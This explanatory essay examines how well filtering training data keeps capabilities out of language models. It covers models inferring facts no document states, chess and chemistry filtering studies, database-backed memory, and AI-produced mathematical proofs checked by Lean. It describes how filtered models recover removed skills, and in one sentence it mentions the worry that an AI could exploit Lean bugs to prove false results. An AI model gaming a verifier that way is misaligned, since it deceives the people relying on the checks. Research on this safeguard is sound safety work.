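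Filtering training data seems to work less well on tendencies than on knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no precise knowledge.

### Facts that the model works out

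A model can learn a fact that no training document states, so filtering out the documents that state it may not be enough. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between familiar cities and a place called only "City 50337". One distance, such as 16,900 km to Sydney, leaves a circle of possible locations. A second distance usually narrows these to two points, and a third picks out one of them. The model learned which city it was, although no document named it and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km away.

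The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, without letting the model write out any reasoning. Across five hidden cities, it named the right one 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the food people eat there. When the researchers put up to 200 of the distances in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it essentially failed, so it had probably worked out the city during training.

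In another task, models trained on coin flips had to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. No single flip reveals which coin it is, and a statistician would need at least 122 flips to be 90% confident. The probabilities that the models gave for the two answers identified the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought 2024 models were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared.

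Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much of a skill a model can learn without examples of it. They trained small chess models only on games in which no king is ever in check (under attack). A player in check must end the attack at once, so most ordinary moves become illegal. The researchers then tested the models at the first check in new games.

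| Test at the first check | Trained without checks | Trained normally |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies | 65–68% | 68–71% |
| Preferred the legal move on both of two boards, where a move legal on one is illegal on the other | 65–78% | 93–97% |

The models could choose a good reply from the legal ones almost as well as normal models, but they had learned the rule itself less well. Moves are good for much the same reasons with or without a check, whereas the rule matters mainly when there is one.

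One chemistry skill barely appeared without direct training. A common notation writes molecules as strings of characters and uses matching digits to mark where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never been trained to predict the closing digit gave it a probability of 0.0004. The digit is a convention of the notation, which may be why the rest of the training helped so little.

Real filters also miss some documents. For replies to check, Marosi and Antal found a simple relation between the share *f* of examples that remain and the odds that the model makes a legal move rather than one that leaves the king under attack:

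odds = *f* × (odds with all examples) + (1 − *f*) × (odds with none)

This comparison assumes the models are equally good at the rest of the game. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of making a legal move when trained on all the examples (odds of 19 to 1) and a 50% chance when trained on none (1 to 1). If a filter misses 10% of the examples, the odds are 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8 to 1, or a 74% chance. Removing 90% of the examples therefore removes less than half of the 45-point gain. The same relation worked for a larger model's knowledge of capital cities, but most other skills needed an adjusted version.

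As models improve, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens, which makes filtering look more effective. But a better model also needs less data to learn the missing skill later. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability.

Developers could try to remove the hints as well. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) did this for 15 points of grammar. After removing every sentence that directly illustrated a point, the study also removed the 60,000 remaining sentences that contributed most to learning that point, then retrained the models. In all 15 cases, accuracy fell more than it did after removing the same number of random sentences. In a dangerous field, though, many of the hints would probably be in ordinary science that developers want their models to know.

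Another option is to filter out the knowledge and also train the model against it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeatedly pushed a model away from medical knowledge while it learned everything else from filtered text. At 1 billion parameters, the model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to reach an unfiltered model's level as a model trained with filtering alone.

### Facts kept in a database

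A more radical solution is to keep facts out of the parameters from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to look facts up instead of memorizing them. Another model first rewrote the training text, inserting a database query and its answer before each fact. Before Napoleon's date of birth, for example, the text contained a query for "Napoleon, birth date" and the database's answer. The model was trained to predict the query but not the answer, so it learned to look up the date without being trained to memorize it.

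The database held 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia. When a model with 382 million parameters used it to write short biographies, 31.9% of the claims were correct, compared with 14% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34% for one about 18 times larger. Disconnecting the database reduced the figure to 12.8%.

Operators can make such a model forget a fact by deleting its entry. In a test with invented authors, this removed the chosen facts without harming the model's other knowledge or abilities. The usual methods retrain the model, which tends to damage related knowledge.

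But the separation is incomplete. Without the database, the model still correctly completed 38.5% of a set of simple factual statements, compared with 52% for the ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues tested only small models, and their database holds only single facts about named things, so it has no obvious place for a skill such as planning an experiment.

Deleting an entry also doesn't remove what other entries imply. If the database no longer contains Napoleon's date of birth but still records that he died in May 1821 at the age of 51, anyone can work out that he was born in 1769 or 1770. A developer who wants to remove a fact has to consider what the model could infer from the remaining facts.

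### The argument for a ceiling

If a model could never go beyond what its training data stated, filtering would be a nearly perfect safeguard. Some people make the same assumption when they forecast what AI will be able to do:

1. A language model only recombines material from its training data.
2. Recombining material can't produce anything that the material doesn't already contain.
3. The training data contain only what people already know.
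4. So a language model can't discover anything that people don't already know.

If this is right, AI may become faster and cheaper than human experts but never exceed their combined knowledge, which would rule out many of the dangers people fear from superhuman AI.

The second premise fails under either meaning of "contain". If it means "state", the premise is false, because the small network that learned clock addition gave correct answers to thousands of sums that were not in its training data. If it means "imply", the premise may be true, but it sets no useful limit. The axioms of mathematics imply every theorem that anyone will prove from them, and mathematicians still make discoveries. If each step of a ten-step proof can use any of 1,000 known techniques, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences, and people have tried almost none of them.

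The third premise is also out of date. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, even if nobody knew beforehand which ones would succeed.

### What happened in mathematics

A defender of the argument could say that adding numbers on a clock is hardly a discovery. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported in April 2026 that no single AI result was yet a world-beating breakthrough, though some were good enough for professional journals.

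The next month, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant field, so it may well have recombined existing ideas, but nobody had found that combination in 80 years. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

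According to *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), OpenAI released 372 major results at once on October 6. The best known is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns a network of points, each of which must get one of many colors. Every link has a rule by which the color at one end determines the color at the other. If some coloring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a color for one point and following the links, then trying another color if that fails. The conjecture is that when even the best coloring breaks a few rules, and there are enough colors, it is extremely hard even to tell a network where 99% of the rules can be satisfied from one where at most 1% can.

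Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked toward a proof for years. She wrote to him that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors. She said this code was neither of the two known from earlier work, and called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper horribly written and suspected a more natural proof might exist.

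Two other results from that day count against the idea that models only repeat what experts think. One is a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, which cuts the growth in the number of steps for an *n*-by-*n* table from roughly *n*<sup>2.373</sup> to *n*<sup>2.25</sup>. Aaronson says the approach is completely different from earlier ones. The other result answers a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most researchers expected.

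People were not far behind OpenAI on unique games. Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumors of OpenAI's proof in September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). He and two graduate students rushed out a 95-page paper proving a related but weaker statement, also using a new code, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

In November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that AI had proved a conjecture he co-wrote in 2009 about the limits of quantum computers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an extension of a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

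### A search that still relies on a human idea

Progress has been different on elliptic curves, which are equations of the form *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> + *ax* + *b*. A curve's *rank* is, roughly, the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. High ranks are very rare. A curve of rank at least 28 set the record in 2006, and one of rank at least 29 broke it in 2024. Bischoff then reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude had beaten the 2024 record in days.

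By November 2026, people using AI had raised the record rank to at least 32. *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, reports that they searched roughly 10<sup>19</sup> curves and found three of that rank. But every record used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies developed in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular kind of surface. The mathematician Andrej Dujella stressed that the geometric object behind the records was "constructed by a human two decades ago".

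This supports a weaker version of the ceiling argument, in which AI applies human methods on a huge scale but doesn't invent new ones. As a general claim, that is contradicted by the new code and the new way to multiply tables. The curves also don't show a limit that applies only to AI, since no human has found a better method either. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

### Why mathematics is a special case

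Most of these successes come from a field where answers can be checked reliably. A program called Lean can verify some of the proofs step by step, including those of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines long. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the October proofs so far, but Lean can check a proof that nobody understands.

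A good checker turns rare successes into reliable ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000:

- With a perfect checker, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, and the checker identifies it.
- With a checker that also accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 5 correct solutions and 50 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right.
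- With no checker, someone who picks one of the 5,000 attempts at random has a 0.1% chance of being right.

The day after its October release, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics papers and corrected 14 because of sign errors, Huxiu reports. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result verified by Lean had needed to be retracted, while several unverified ones had been wrong. Lean has had bugs that made it possible to prove that 0 = 1, and Aaronson wants the remaining ones fixed before an AI exploits them.

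The 2026 results therefore refute the claim that training data set a general ceiling, but they don't show that AI will advance equally fast in every field. Forecasters have to consider, for each field, how quickly and reliably a model can find out whether it was right. Hacking resembles mathematics here, because an attempted break-in either works or doesn't, usually within seconds. A plan to gain political power may take years to succeed or fail, and its author can't repeat it thousands of times.

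How long filtering will work depends partly on how easily a model can test its guesses about what was removed. A model that guesses a missing rule of a programming language can run a program to test it, but testing a guess about a missing fact in biology may require a laboratory. Filtering could therefore remain useful for longer in biology, even if models become equally good at guessing in both fields.
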